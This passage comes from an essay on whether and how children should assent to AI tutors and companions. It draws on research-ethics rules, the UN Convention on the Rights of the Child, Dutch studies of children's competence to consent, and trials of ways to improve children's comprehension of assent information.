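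The lack of a review board is a good reason to create some review, but a weak reason to stop asking children for their assent. Van de Poel thinks individual consent cannot be relied on this heavily. It can be hard to find everyone a new technology will affect, and if each of them had to consent, any one of them could veto it for all the others. The information they would need may not exist yet. He instead proposes sixteen conditions, including that a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment, that the people in it are informed, can influence it and can withdraw, and that vulnerable people are either left out, given extra protection or given a particular share of the benefit.

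Van de Poel's first two worries hardly apply to Maya, because the school has a list of everyone in her class and the other children can carry on if she refuses. The lack of information is a real problem, because nobody knows what a year with the tutor will do, so her teacher cannot tell her. An elected school board might be the democratic body he has in mind, if it looked at the effects on children as well as the price. Probably no such body has approved Leo's app.

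### Daily life as the yardstick

The research rules define minimal risk by comparison with healthy children's daily lives, so more AI products will look ordinary as more children use them, even if nobody knows whether they are safe.

This reasoning is already used with adults. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* judged that typing personal details into its tutor was no riskier than using a typical AI system, and argued that the tutor was not a new exposure because students already used commercial chatbots for coursework. That is fair enough for university students. But a third of nine-year-olds in the US survey described earlier had used a chatbot or companion, and applying the same reasoning to them would justify one unproven product by their use of another. A review board could avoid this by comparing a product with risks that adults have good reason to accept for children, such as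 those of riding a bicycle, rather than with whatever children already do.

Even minimal-risk research normally requires assent, so a looser standard would not by itself remove the question of assent. In schools, an exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations might. It applies to research in ordinary educational settings on normal educational practices, provided that the research is unlikely to harm students' chance to learn required material. This covers most comparisons of teaching methods and curricula. Boards may apply the exemption to research with children, as Ohio University's *Exempt Categories revised Common Rule 2019* shows.

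Such comparisons are now easy to run. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes four-week, teacher-led trials in English secondary schools, in which an online platform randomly assigned each pupil to an AI science tutor or to a control group that could not open the relevant material. If Maya's teacher joined a similar trial, and a review board considered AI tutors a normal educational practice by then, the federal rules would not require anyone to seek Maya's assent.

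Adopting the research rules wholesale for AI use is a problem because an exemption may mean they require nothing in a classroom. The reasons for the rules carry over better than the rules themselves. A child randomly assigned to go without a tutor for a month, so that adults can learn whether the tutor works, has given something up for other people, even if the study is exempt.

### Safe design instead of assent

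Many people who worry about children and AI would focus on regulating the products instead of seeking children's assent. Regulators ban lead in toy paint rather than asking children to assent to it, and the ban protects every child, including those who cannot read a warning and those who would ignore it.

Radesky and colleagues place the greatest burden of making "social AI", meaning chatbots that imitate human social behaviour, safe on industry and policymakers. For products that minors use, they want limits on data collection and targeted marketing, thorough safety testing, no sexual content, and fewer features that encourage compulsive use. They say a chatbot should build rapport only where that serves a specific purpose, such as effective tutoring, and never to create attachment for its own sake.

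An assent screen could make matters worse. Suppose Leo's app warned him that some people become dependent on companions, and he tapped "I understand". If he were still talking to it at three in the morning a month later, the company could say he had known the risk, which would shift some of the blame onto him even though the tap had done nothing to help him.

This seems right about dangerous products. No agreement by a fourteen-year-old could justify an AI companion that makes sexual advances to him. In research, too, adults remove the unacceptable options before anyone asks the child. A ban on companions for minors would remove the whole category, but it would help only if it kept children out, and popular chatbots with an official minimum age of 13 have not kept out nine-year-olds.

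But safe design does not serve every purpose of assent. Maya's tutor could pass every safety test and still embarrass her in front of her friends. The company behind a well-designed companion could still put Leo in an experiment without telling him. Design rules govern what companies may offer children in general, so somebody still has to find out what a particular child minds.

### The right to be heard

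Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child supports a similar conclusion without relying on the comparison with research. It gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them freely in all matters that affect her, and it requires adults to give those views due weight according to her age and maturity. An AI tutor that she uses every day affects her, so this right applies whether its use is called research, treatment or schoolwork.

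The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, in *General comment No. 25* (2021), explains how governments should apply the Convention to digital technology. It consulted 709 children in 28 countries, one of whom wanted to know "what really happens with my data". Several of its recommendations bear directly on Maya and Leo:

- Companies should consult children when they develop products, and explain their terms of service in language that suits a child's age.
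- Where a company relies on consent to process a child's data, it should get informed and freely given consent beforehand, from the child or from a parent, depending on her age and capacities.
- Children should be able to withdraw that consent, and to object to digital surveillance, including at school.
- Schools should not use technology that reports a child's activity to her parents without her knowledge or consent.

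The committee wants governments to protect children as well as listen to them. It asks governments to ban commercial profiling of children, to make companies assess their effects on children's rights and publish the results, and to ensure that automated systems do not influence children's behaviour or emotions. Taken literally, the last request is so broad that it would rule out a tutor that encourages Maya to try a hard word again, as well as a companion that makes Leo feel guilty for logging off.

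The rights-based argument applies to more situations than the research argument but requires less in each. Article 12 requires adults to give a child's views due weight but lets them decide otherwise, so a school that listened carefully to Maya and then kept her on the tutor could still have respected it. The Convention also binds governments, and the United States has signed but never ratified it, so Maya's school district has no legal duty under it.

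### Where Maya and Leo fit

Children are least likely to know about the uses of AI that most resemble research. An experiment on how to keep users of AI companions talking has nearly all the features that lead researchers to ask for assent: random assignment, uncertain effects and a purpose that mainly serves someone else. Training a model on children's conversations is the next closest, because the children supply the material and other people get most of the benefit. An AI toy that sends recordings to its maker is similar, although a three-year-old can hardly assent to that, so her parents would have to decide. A general assistant that answers one question about volcanoes and stores nothing resembles research least, and is not very different from an encyclopaedia.

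The argument supports asking Leo about the hidden uses, tests and training, much more than about the evening conversations. He started the conversations himself, without an adult enrolling him, and whether they are good for him depends mostly on how the company designed the app. But nobody told him about any tests or training, and he is old enough to understand a plain description of both and refuse them while keeping the companion.

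Maya's lessons are closer to ordinary medical care. Her teacher should explain the tutor and take her objections seriously, but does not need her agreement to every reading session. If the company wants her recordings to improve its product, or the school wants her in a trial, that part is effectively research, and she should be able to refuse it and still get her reading lesson. She needs more than Leo does in one respect, because he can close the app whenever he likes and she has to get an adult to let her stop.

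## At what age a child can assent

Leo, who is fourteen, is old enough to assent by any standard in the research debate. Maya is nine. The National Commission would have asked for her assent, Wendler would wait until she is fourteen, and some writers think her age should not decide the matter. They disagree partly about what children can do and partly about how much a child must be able to do for her assent to be meaningful.

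### Seven, fourteen and twelve

The National Commission chose seven as the age at which children can assent. It was probably right that seven-year-olds can understand what will happen in a study, but less right that they understand why. *Child's assent in research* (Waligora, Dranseika and Piasecki, 2014) describes a 1991 experiment in which most five- and six-year-olds could explain reasonably well what they would do in a psychological study, but only 10% understood its purpose. If seven-year-olds are not much different, they are mostly agreeing to the experience, which can be enough when a review board and a parent deal with the rest.

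Wendler's age threshold of fourteen follows from a stricter standard of understanding, but *Assent in paediatric research* proposes using it only until someone develops a way to test individual children.

A Dutch team led by the child psychiatrist Irma Hein has since adapted such a test and, based on the results, proposed an age of twelve. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (Hein, De Vries and colleagues, 2015) recommends that from twelve until adulthood the child and a parent both consent, each with their own information sheet and form. The team wants to keep the parent's consent because a twelve-year-old who can weigh up a drug trial may still be unable to keep track of the family's plans or get herself to the hospital. Dutch law already requires both signatures for research, and evaluations there found that disagreements between parents and children were not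 a concern.

This changes less than it seems to for a child whose assent a US review board would have required anyway, because either she or her parent can already veto her participation. She does gain a right to the full explanation, regardless of how mature a board thinks she is.

Much of the difference between these ages comes from the standard each author applies. In 1982, Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell tested how well 96 people aged 9 to 21 made decisions about medical treatment. Waligora and colleagues cite the study as evidence that nine-year-olds can take a meaningful part in such decisions. Grootens-Wiegers, Hein and colleagues (2017), in *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents*, cite it for the same point, but they also use it, along with other research, to support the claim that children are as competent as adults at fourteen or fifteen. The same experiment can therefore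 support an age of nine or fourteen, depending on whether children have to decide sensibly or as well as adults.

### The Dutch study

Hein, Troost and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research*, tested 161 patients aged 6 to 18, with an average age of 10.6. All were eligible for real studies at Dutch hospitals, in departments ranging from allergy to cancer. Ten of the thirteen studies were randomised trials.

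The tool, known as the MacCAT-CR, is an interview of 15 to 20 minutes, originally written for adults. The interviewer explains the study in pieces and asks questions about it, which cover four abilities:

- **Understanding:** the child can say what the study is and what will happen in it.
- **Appreciation:** she sees what taking part, or not taking part, would mean for her.
- **Reasoning:** she can compare her options by their consequences.
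- **Expressing a choice:** she can say what she wants.

In *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool*, Hein, Troost and colleagues (2012) adapted the tool for children. They put the questions into simple Dutch and replaced the cards of text with pictures of unfamiliar procedures. They also added questions about what the child's parents and friends would think if she took part, because children depend on other people's approval more than adults do.

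To test the interview, the team compared its results with expert judgement. They planned to film the ordinary conversation in which a researcher asked for consent, and to have child psychiatrists, psychologists or medical ethicists watch it and decide whether the child was competent. The experts knew the same four criteria. By this reference standard, 54 of the 161 children were incompetent, compared with 61 by the interview.

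The two methods often disagreed about individual children. In the study, the interview's overall accuracy was 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one child the experts had judged competent and one they had judged incompetent, the interview would give the competent child the higher score about 78% of the time.

The team then found that age alone predicted the result of the interview with an accuracy of 0.90. Of the children who passed, 90% were at least 9.6 years old (sensitivity), and of those who failed, 90% were younger than 11.2 (specificity). Hein and colleagues conclude that competence is unlikely below 9.6 and probable above 11.2. The best single cut-off was 10.4 years, with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 84%.

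The 90% specificity for the older group means that an age limit of 11.2 years would keep out 90% of the children who are not competent. It is not the share of children over 11.2 who are competent.

*Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2015) used data from the same 161 children and found that age accounted for about 56% of the variation in who passed, and intelligence for another 13%. Sex, ethnicity, parents' education and experience of illness added very little.

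The risk and complexity of the study also made no significant difference to whether a child passed, though most people expect a riskier or more complicated decision to demand more of a child. Only 16 of the children faced a study in the higher risk category, which is too few to rule out an effect of risk. Of the 36 children with a simple study, 31 passed, compared with 69 of the 125 with a complicated one, but the difference was no longer significant once the team allowed for age, intelligence and other factors. Hein and colleagues suggest that a clear explanation may make up for a complicated study. If so, the finding on complexity holds only where somebody explains the study clearly.

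A pilot study used another version of the interview with children deciding about genetic tests for heart disease and found similar ages. *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent* puts the lower age at 10.0 and the upper age at 11.8, but the study included only 17 children.

A deeper problem with all of these figures is that nobody knows for certain which children are competent. Both the experts and the people who rated the interviews were giving their opinions. Hein (2026), in *Wilsbekwaamheid beoordelen* ("Assessing decision-making competence"), recalls that Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, withdrew her team's review of competence tests for this reason. Cochrane held that a test's sensitivity and specificity cannot be known without a gold standard to compare it with. Hein still recommends the MacCAT interviews as the best-researched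 option for difficult cases. The ages are best read as those at which a panel of professionals tends to judge Dutch patients competent.

### One thousand children

Suppose researchers have 1,000 possible participants aged 6 to 18 and want to let the competent ones decide for themselves. Assume 600 are competent, which is close to the proportion in the Dutch study, where 100 of 161 passed the interview. The researchers have no time for interviews, so they let everyone older than 10.4 years decide.

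Of the 600 competent children, 81% are over 10.4 years old, so the rule lets 486 decide and wrongly excludes the other 114. Of the 400 who are not competent, 84% are under 10.4, so the rule correctly excludes 336 and wrongly admits the other 64.

The rule therefore gets 178 children wrong. About one in nine of those it lets decide is not competent, and a quarter of those it turns away are. The researchers could pick another age, but that mostly swaps one mistake for the other:

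| Minimum age | Competent children wrongly excluded | Incompetent children wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 60 | 64 or more |
| 10.4 | 114 | 64 |
| 11.2 | 114 or more | 40 |

(The entries with "or more" are lower limits. Raising the minimum age can only exclude more children, and lowering it can only admit more.)

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of competent children. Suppose the decision were harder and only 300 of the 1,000 were competent. If the rule's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would admit 243 competent children and 112 who were not, so nearly a third of those admitted would not be competent to decide. A company that used the hospital study's age of 10.4 for its own sign-up screen would be assuming that its terms are as easy to understand as a drug trial that a trained interviewer has explained in simple Dutch.

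Whether it is worse to let a child decide too early or to exclude her wrongly depends on who else must agree. If Maya's mother also has to agree, letting Maya decide too early does limited harm, because her mother can still say no. Maya may worry about a decision she doesn't understand, but excluding her wrongly would leave her with no say, which favours a low age. Leo's app asked only for his agreement, so if he were not competent, nobody would be there to catch the mistake. That favours a high age, or requiring a parent's agreement too.

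### A birthday or a judgement

Any age limit will be unfair to somebody. Hein and colleagues give the example of a very intelligent eight-year-old. A limit of twelve would exclude him for four years, even though an interview might show that he can decide.

The sociologist Priscilla Alderson has argued for decades that adults underestimate children like him. Alderson, Sutcliffe and Curtis (2006), in *Children's Competence to Consent to Medical Treatment*, concluded from a study of diabetes care that children sometimes have a much more sophisticated ability to take charge of their own health care than bioethics usually recognises. For *Children's understanding and consent to heart surgery*, Alderson, Bellsham-Revell and colleagues (2022) interviewed 45 practitioners and other experts, and the families of 16 children aged 6 to 15 who were waiting for operations. The researchers object to dividing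 children into competent and incompetent. With the lawyer Jonathan Montgomery, Alderson has proposed that adults start by presuming that a child is competent. The adults at Maya's school would then have the burden of showing that she could not decide.

The Dutch results seem to count against Alderson, because children with more experience of illness did no better in the interview. But Hein and colleagues measured experience crudely, by how long a child had been ill and whether she had been in a trial before. A girl who has injected insulin for five years knows a lot about insulin but perhaps nothing about placebos. Something similar probably applies to AI. After a term with the reading tutor, Maya will know very well what it is like to use, but no more than before about where her recordings go.

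Assessing children individually also requires a good assessor, and doctors and parents are not very good at it. Hein and colleagues cite research showing that doctors tend to find a child competent when she makes the decision they think best for her. *Medical staff's sense of awareness of informed consent for adolescent cancer patients* describes an extreme case, in which clinicians judged all 12 children in a study competent, though none were competent according to the MacCAT-CR. The children were aged 7 to 12 and had attention or behaviour disorders. Parents are generous too. In the Dutch study, there was a parent's opinion for 60 of the children who failed the interview, and 33 of those children were considered able to make a well-considered decision. A box on a sign-up screen in which a parent vouches for a child's maturity would therefore let many such children through.

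Waligora and colleagues worry that if nobody sets an age, adults will not ask for children's assent at all. They point to the Polish part of a large study of the genetics of asthma, in which nurses took blood samples and nasal swabs from schoolchildren and did skin-prick tests. The study plan did not include asking for the children's assent. When researchers later gave questionnaires to 706 of the children, aged 6 to 14, 42% said that nobody had asked their opinion. Waligora and colleagues suspect that busy researchers treat a vague requirement as one more piece of paperwork to avoid. They propose that researchers ask every child from school age, which they put at five to seven, and that review boards be allowed to lower this age but not raise it. They still want researchers to fit the explanation to each child.

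*Operationalization of assent for research participation in pre-adolescent children* (2022) gives some support to that worry. It reviewed 57 studies that described how they sought assent, and found that their criteria for judging a child's capacity varied significantly.

The case for a fixed minimum age is stronger for AI products than in hospitals. A doctor can misjudge a child's maturity but has at least met her, while a company cannot see the child and usually gains when she says yes. If the rules let the company decide which children are mature enough, it will probably decide that nearly all of them are. A trained adult also cannot interview every child who downloads an app. Hein and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise for research, with a general age limit, individual tests for children between ten and twelve, and tests for older children only where there is a particular reason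 for doubt. A school could do something similar by having a teacher ask a few questions.

None of this sets a minimum age for listening to a child. If a six-year-old says her talking bear frightens her at night, her parents can turn it off without first testing her competence.

### Calm decisions and upset ones

The Dutch children decided under good conditions. An adult explained the study to them, and families considering research usually have time to think and talk it over. Psychologists call thinking in calm conditions like these *cold cognition*. *Hot cognition* is thinking under strong emotion, which tends to produce quick, intuitive responses. Hein and colleagues describe decisions about joining research as generally cold, and decisions about treatment as more likely to be hot when time is short or the risks are serious.

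The difference between cold and hot situations seems to matter most for teenagers. According to Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues, adolescents take about as many risks as children and adults do in cold situations, but more in hot ones, especially with friends around. They attribute this to two brain systems that mature at different speeds. The reward system becomes unusually responsive in adolescence, so even a small success feels very good. The prefrontal cortex, which supports impulse control and planning, keeps developing into early adulthood. A fourteen-year-old can therefore reason well about a risk in a cold situation but still ignore it in a hot one.

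They illustrate this with Elsa, who developed diabetes at four. At ten she understood how to adjust her insulin pump so well that her parents only had to supervise her loosely. At twelve she started secondary school, did not tell her new friends about the disease, and often took the pump off. At the doctor's office she was friendly and apologetic and promised to do better. At fourteen she was in intensive care. She would probably have done well in an interview about her treatment at any time in those years, because she always understood it.

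Leo opens his AI companion alone in his room after a quarrel with his brother, wanting someone to take his side. His situation is closer to Elsa's at school than to that of a patient looking at an information sheet with his mother. At eleven at night he types out the whole argument, though on a Saturday morning he could probably explain sensibly why he might not want a company to keep a record of his family's arguments.

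It is uncertain how far the research applies to him. The review dates from 2017 and describes the neuroscience as a young field with many open questions. Its evidence is mostly about excitement, rewards and the presence of friends, and loneliness may affect decisions differently. An AI companion is also not a friend in the room, although it may be designed to feel like one. The Dutch ages seem to be a poor guide to what a teenager can decide when he is upset, though it is less clear how much worse he decides then.

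A better test of competence would not solve this. Critics of the MacCAT have long complained that the interviews measure reasoning but leave out emotions and values. But even an interview that covered emotions would assess Leo in one mood and would not show whether he is competent in another.

Adults also make bad decisions when they are upset, but we still accept that they can agree to things. It would be wrong to treat everything Leo does in the evening as unchosen. He can decide to talk to the app tonight and do something else tomorrow if he regrets it. Questions with lasting effects, such as whether the company may keep his conversations or train a model on them, can wait until a calmer day.

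### What to ask at seven, ten and thirteen

At seven, a child can answer questions about what she will do and how it feels. A teacher can ask whether she would like to read to the tablet, whether she minds it correcting her, and whether she would rather do it somewhere quieter. The explanation has to be short and somebody has to repeat it, because attention matures between seven and ten, according to Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues, and memory keeps improving until about twelve. Adults should decide about recordings, data and long-term risks, and the child's yes should never switch on anything her parents have not already allowed.

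**At ten**, a child's age is least useful for judging what she can do. Children's reasoning improves a lot between eight and eleven, and their ability to spot risks between six and ten, so two pupils at the same table may differ considerably in both. The teacher could explain one thing that the children cannot see for themselves, such as that the company keeps recordings of their voices, and ask each child to say in her own words what that means. A child who can do so should have a say in the decision alongside her parents. If she can't, it is still worth asking her the questions for a seven-year-old. Maya, at nine, is below the age at which the Dutch team would test her. But in the worked example an age limit of 9.6 excluded 60 competent children, and a two-minute conversation could help the teacher find out whether Maya is competent too.

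At thirteen, most children could probably handle the full question, including what the company stores, who reads it and what the company is testing, if someone explains it as patiently as the Dutch interviewers did. The company should ask separately from the sign-up screen, at a quiet time of day, and allow at least a day for an answer, keeping the settings off until then. Hein and colleagues would also have a parent agree until the child reaches adulthood, whereas US privacy law stops requiring this at thirteen. Under their approach, Leo would have to talk to his parents about an app they have never asked about. He would hate that, and a company could reasonably offer him a version that stores nothing, which he could use without having that conversation.

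## What tests of comprehension in research have found

Leo could still misunderstand what he was agreeing to, even with a quiet Saturday morning, a plain explanation and a day to think. Researchers check for this with a comprehension test, a set of questions about what a person has just read or heard. The results vary widely, partly because of differences among the children and the tests.

### What will happen, and why

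Rona Abramovitch's team found that most five- and six-year-olds knew what would happen in a study, but only 10% knew why. Waligora and colleagues report that the team tested only 21 children of that age, so the 10% is about two children.

In 2005, Tara Burke and colleagues got much better results than Abramovitch had, when they explained biomedical research in modules written for the children's age. Of the six- to nine-year-olds, 73% understood the purpose of the study, 62% could say what the doctors and nurses would do, 64% could describe the risks and 56% the benefits. Only 24% could define "research", compared with 72% of adults, so it seems that a child can know what a particular study is for without being able to say what research is. Some of the improvement must come from age, but the explanations probably helped too.

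Other researchers found less understanding. Nancy Ondrusek and colleagues ran a pilot study with 18 healthy children and concluded that those under nine understood little or nothing about most aspects of the study. Elisabeth Susman's team tested 44 people aged 7 to 20 and found that they understood concrete information better than abstract ideas. The adolescents and young adults understood the abstract ideas no better than the children did.

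Waligora and colleagues suspect that bad explanations account for some of the poor results. This is hard to check because researchers rarely publish what they told the children. According to *Operationalization of assent for research participation in pre-adolescent children*, only 13 of 79 studies that enrolled children published this information.

Scores on comprehension tests also depend on the type of question. A child who is asked what could go wrong in a study has to come up with an answer, but on a multiple-choice question she only has to recognise the right one. *Comprehension by Caregivers and Adolescents of Clinical Trial Information* (Blake, Antal and colleagues, 2023) cites a review in which people did better on multiple-choice questions.

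Some tests are even easier to pass. For *Children's Understanding of Informed Assents in Research Studies*, Cotrim, Granja and colleagues (2021) gave 52 Portuguese patients aged 10 to 17 a list of 17 statements about a heart scan. The patients scored close to the maximum on most of them, and those under 14 did about as well as the older ones. But as the paper describes the scoring, a child got two points for agreeing with a statement, one for being unsure and none for disagreeing, so a child who agreed with everything would have got full marks.

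So there is little point in comparing one study's percentages with another's. Comparisons within a study, where different children get different explanations and then take the same test, are more useful.

### Clearer forms, stories and videos

Soll, Guraiib and colleagues (2020), in *Improving assent in health research*, looked for experiments on how to help children understand and found 19, with 2,805 participants in seven countries. They considered the evidence too weak for firm recommendations. Only ten were randomised trials, and in six of those it was unclear how the researchers had assigned children to groups. Twelve of the 19 used imaginary studies, so the children were not deciding about anything that would really happen to them.

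The review includes two trials by Alan Tait, who later worked with Geisser on the definition of assent, and others by teams under Murphy, O'Lonergan, Adcock and Barnett. All six compared a standard form or explanation with something meant to be clearer:

| Trial | Participants | Average score, standard version | Average score, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tait (2007) | 190, aged 7–17 | 60.4% | 68.5% (clearer form with pictures) |
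| Murphy (2007) | 187, aged 15–19 | 71.7% | 80.5% (simpler text with pictures) |
| O'Lonergan (2011) | 170, aged 11–14 | 44% | 51.2% (slides with video and voice-over) |
| Tait (2015) | 135, aged 10–17 | 49.2% | 64.7% (interactive iPad program) |
| Adcock (2012) | 217, aged 7–11 | 78.5% | 71.8% (picture booklet) |
| Barnett (2005) | 374, aged 9–11 | 70.4% | 66.9% (questions and answers), 64.2% (story) |

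Tait's clearer form, for an imaginary study of nausea after surgery, had simpler language, larger type, bullet points and pictures. A gain of eight percentage points is useful, but it amounts to only about one more correct answer in twelve. The younger children gained more than the older ones. Murphy's team used fewer words, shorter sentences and less passive voice, but also added pictures, so it is unclear which change helped.

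Tait's iPad program produced the largest gain, perhaps because it gave the children exercises and corrected their mistakes. But Blake and colleagues point out that in both Tait's and O'Lonergan's trials, the children with the paper version had no staff member to go through it with them. The trials therefore show that a good program is better than a sheet of paper, but they don't show that it is better than a person.

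Blake and colleagues compared a consent video with a written form explained by a coordinator, in 79 adolescents aged 12 to 17 who were joining real asthma trials. The video had five sections, and viewers had to answer two or three questions after each one before continuing. On a scale from 17, for getting everything wrong, to 51, the adolescents averaged 41.1 after the video and 42.3 with the coordinator. The difference is small, but the team could not establish that the video was about as good for adolescents. Their parents did about equally well with either, and 20 weeks later those who had watched the video understood more. The team had planned to assign families at random, but one of the asthma trials filled up too quickly, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

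Shorter videos do not seem to improve comprehension much either. In *Short-Form Video Informed Consent Compared With Written Consent* (2024), Afolabi, Cheung and colleagues showed a 90-second TikTok-style video to about half of 435 people aged 13 to 24 and gave the others a written form. Both described an imaginary programme to help people stop vaping. The video group scored an average of 8.8 out of 11 and the written group 8.6, and there was no significant difference among the 13- to 17-year-olds either. Neither group did well on privacy: 59% of the video group and just under half of the written group selected loss of privacy as a possible risk. Yet on average both groups said they would be likely to join. *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video* (2025) reports a larger trial in Zimbabwe in which video and paper gave identical average scores, though all 921 participants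 were adults under 25.

The last two rows of the table suggest that pictures and stories do not always improve children's understanding. Children given Adcock's sixteen-page picture booklet scored lower on average than those given the two-page standard form, though the two described different studies and the booklet's subject may have been harder. Yet 34.7% of the children got everything right with the booklet, compared with 22.1% with the form. In Barnett's trial, too, the story had the lowest average but the most children who got every question on a topic right. Child-friendly formats may suit some children very well and confuse others, in which case it would make sense to offer standard forms as well.

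More specific help looks promising. Lally and colleagues, also in Soll's review, gave some of their 120 participants, aged 16 to 19, a leaflet correcting common misconceptions about an HIV vaccine trial. Those given the leaflet averaged 80.2%, against 72.1% for those who had only the consent form, but they did no better on topics the leaflet left out. Ulph's team had 106 children aged 7 to 11 play a game in which they picked the most likely of several outcomes. The children scored 90% when pie charts showed the chances, 79% with percentages and 64% with phrases such as "1 in 100".

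Whether parents are present during the explanation can matter too. In *A randomized study of a method for optimizing adolescent assent* (2017), Annett, Brody and colleagues separated some adolescents from their parents while staff explained an asthma trial. Weisleder (2020), in *Helping Them Decide*, reports that those adolescents asked more questions and were more engaged. According to Soll and colleagues, however, only those aged about fifteen and over understood the risks and benefits better. Leo is slightly younger than that, so separating him from his parents might not change his score.

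Timing may affect how much young people understand. Chappuy's team interviewed 29 young people with cancer or HIV who had recently joined trials. Those who joined more than a week after their diagnosis answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.8% for those who joined sooner. The study was small and the trials were all different, but the result fits the idea that people take in less when they are upset.

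### Two questions before a survey

Friedman's (2016) experiment is the one in Soll's review most like signing up for an app. The participants were 568 gay and bisexual boys aged 14 to 17, who were deciding on their own, online, whether to take part in a real survey about their online behavior. Friedman and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the sign-up. The first gave them information about the study, the second also required them to answer two questions about it correctly, and the third required seven correct answers.

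After the survey, all three groups took a test on the risks and on whether they had been free to refuse. The boys who had only received the information averaged 63%. Those who had to answer two questions averaged 92.5%, and those who had to answer seven averaged 93%. Fewer boys completed the sign-up when it included questions.

The gain of almost 30 points from two questions is far larger than the gain from any form or video in the table. But the final test used the same questions as the sign-up, so some of the boys may have remembered the answers. The boys who dropped out may also have been the ones who understood least. If 63 of 100 boys understood the information and the questions screened out the other 37, everyone left would pass the final test, even if the questions had taught them nothing.

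In a later study, Friedman's two-question version excluded more than a fifth of the teenagers who wanted to take part. Mackenzie, Berger and colleagues (2020), in *Online educational research with middle adolescent populations*, used it for a survey about science lessons, which they advertised on Facebook and Instagram to Australians aged 14 to 17. Of the 338 who said they wanted to take part, 207 answered both questions correctly the first time. The others got a link back to the information and a second chance, and 56 of them succeeded. The remaining 75 could not start the survey.

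If the 56 learned something from rereading the information, the questions helped teach them. Some of them probably guessed, though. The first question had five possible answers and the second had four, so a teenager who avoided repeating a wrong answer had a one-in-four chance of guessing right on the first and a one-in-three chance on the second. Of those who had got only one question wrong, 48% corrected it, which is better than guessing but not hugely so.

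The second question was also a poor test of understanding. The correct answer was a "very small" chance of discomfort rather than a "moderate" one, but a teenager who hated science lessons might reasonably have picked "moderate" after reading every word. The first question was more informative. The most common mistake was to think that taking part was voluntary but that nobody could quit once they had started, and about 13% of the 338 never showed that they knew they could stop.

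D. R. Blake's team (2015) found a much smaller effect than Friedman's. Adding questions to a paper assent form for an imaginary HIV vaccine trial raised the average comprehension score from 74.8% to 81.8%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, with only about 30 teenagers in each of the two groups compared. The true benefit of a few questions could easily be closer to seven points than to thirty, though even seven would be worth the minute they take.

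Researchers who use comprehension questions have to decide what to do after a wrong answer. *Development and Validation of the Sexual Minority Adolescent Rejection Sensitivity Scale* (2022) describes a Dutch online survey that excluded teenagers who could not answer three questions correctly in three attempts. *Youth-Centered Mobile Intervention (Next4You) to Promote Healthy Relationships and Sexual Wellness* (2026) describes a gentler procedure in a programme for young people in or leaving foster care, where a wrong answer brings up a clarifying message and anyone still unsure can ask to talk to a team member before deciding.

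Exclusion makes sense for a survey, because a teenager loses little by missing it. It would be a bad rule for Maya's reading tutor if the children who struggled with the questions were also the ones who most needed help with reading. Excluding children from Leo's app would do no educational harm, but it would only work if the company limited attempts. Otherwise, Leo could get past two questions with four answers each in at most eight taps, without reading anything. The company would also have a reason to write easy questions, since hard ones might drive users away.

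Even researchers seldom use comprehension questions. *Missing assent* (2026), a review of HIV research that included boys under 18, found them in one of 65 studies. In 51 of the studies, the researchers asked for consent without distinguishing between minors and adults.

### Explaining it back

Teach-back tests comprehension through conversation. The child explains the study back to the researcher and tries again after any correction. This avoids lucky guesses and lets the researcher hear what kind of mistake the child has made.

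Brown University's *Child Assent Template* (2020), for ages 13 to 17, includes a simple comprehension test for researchers who ask for assent by phone or in conversation. They ask the teenager what the study is about, what she will have to do, what one of the risks is, whether the study will help her and whether she has to be in it. If she cannot answer, they go back over that section of the form with her. For online studies, the template instead has a link that "confirms that you have read and understood" the document when clicked, so the teenager does not have to show that she understands it.

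Children are not good judges of how well they have understood. In Tait's 2007 trial, children generally overestimated their understanding, and so did children and parents in O'Lonergan's. Most of the children in Adcock's trial said they understood the picture booklet better than the form, although their average score was lower. Cotrim and colleagues found that children who felt they understood more also tended to score higher. These findings are compatible, because a child who understands more than her classmates may feel surer than they do while all of them overestimate their understanding. Asking "Do you understand?" might help a teacher notice which child understands least, but a yes is not evidence that a child has understood enough.

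The experts on Tait and Geisser's panel preferred conversation to quizzes. When they divided 100 points among ways to assess whether a child can assent, they gave an average of 19 to teach-back, 8 to a short quiz, and 6 to the standardised competence interview that Hein's team adapted.

Little evidence supports this preference. None of the 19 experiments in Soll's review tested the full cycle of explaining, correcting and trying again. The closest was probably another study by Abramovitch's team, from 1995, which described three studies to 177 children aged 7 to 12 and asked 46 of them probing questions after each description. Those 46 understood the purpose and the good things about the studies better than the other children did, but understood the bad things no better. If that holds more generally, an adult who uses teach-back should spend extra time on the risks.

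Teach-back also requires someone with the time to do it. Maya's teacher could do it with a few children at once, though a shy child might repeat the first child's answer. An AI tutor could ask the questions and respond to the answers, but then the company that makes it would be judging whether its own explanation had worked.

### How much understanding is enough

An average of 68.5% is better than 60.4%, but none of these experiments can settle what score a child needs to be in a study. Averages can also hide individual mistakes. In one real hepatitis B vaccine study in Soll's review, 123 adolescents averaged 85.8% after reading a simplified form, but only 56.1% of them answered every question correctly. The type of mistake matters, because a child who forgets how many visits there are can still agree to the study, while one who thinks she cannot leave has misunderstood what she is agreeing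 to.

Tait and Geisser's panel required only a basic grasp of the study and of how it applies to the child. When the panel divided 100 points among the elements of meaningful assent for children aged 7 to 11, it gave 24 to understanding the basic information, more than to any other element. It gave fewer than 7 to the ability to reason about the decision and fewer than 2 to the concept of altruism. The panel included no children because Tait and Geisser worried that children could not complete the questionnaire.

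Wendler's standard, which includes the ideas of research, risk and altruism, is much higher than the panel's. How many children pass depends heavily on which standard is used. Most of Burke's six- to nine-year-olds could describe the purpose and risks of the study, which is roughly what the panel asks for. But three quarters of them, and more than a quarter of the adults, could not define "research", and so failed Wendler's first requirement if that is a fair test of it.

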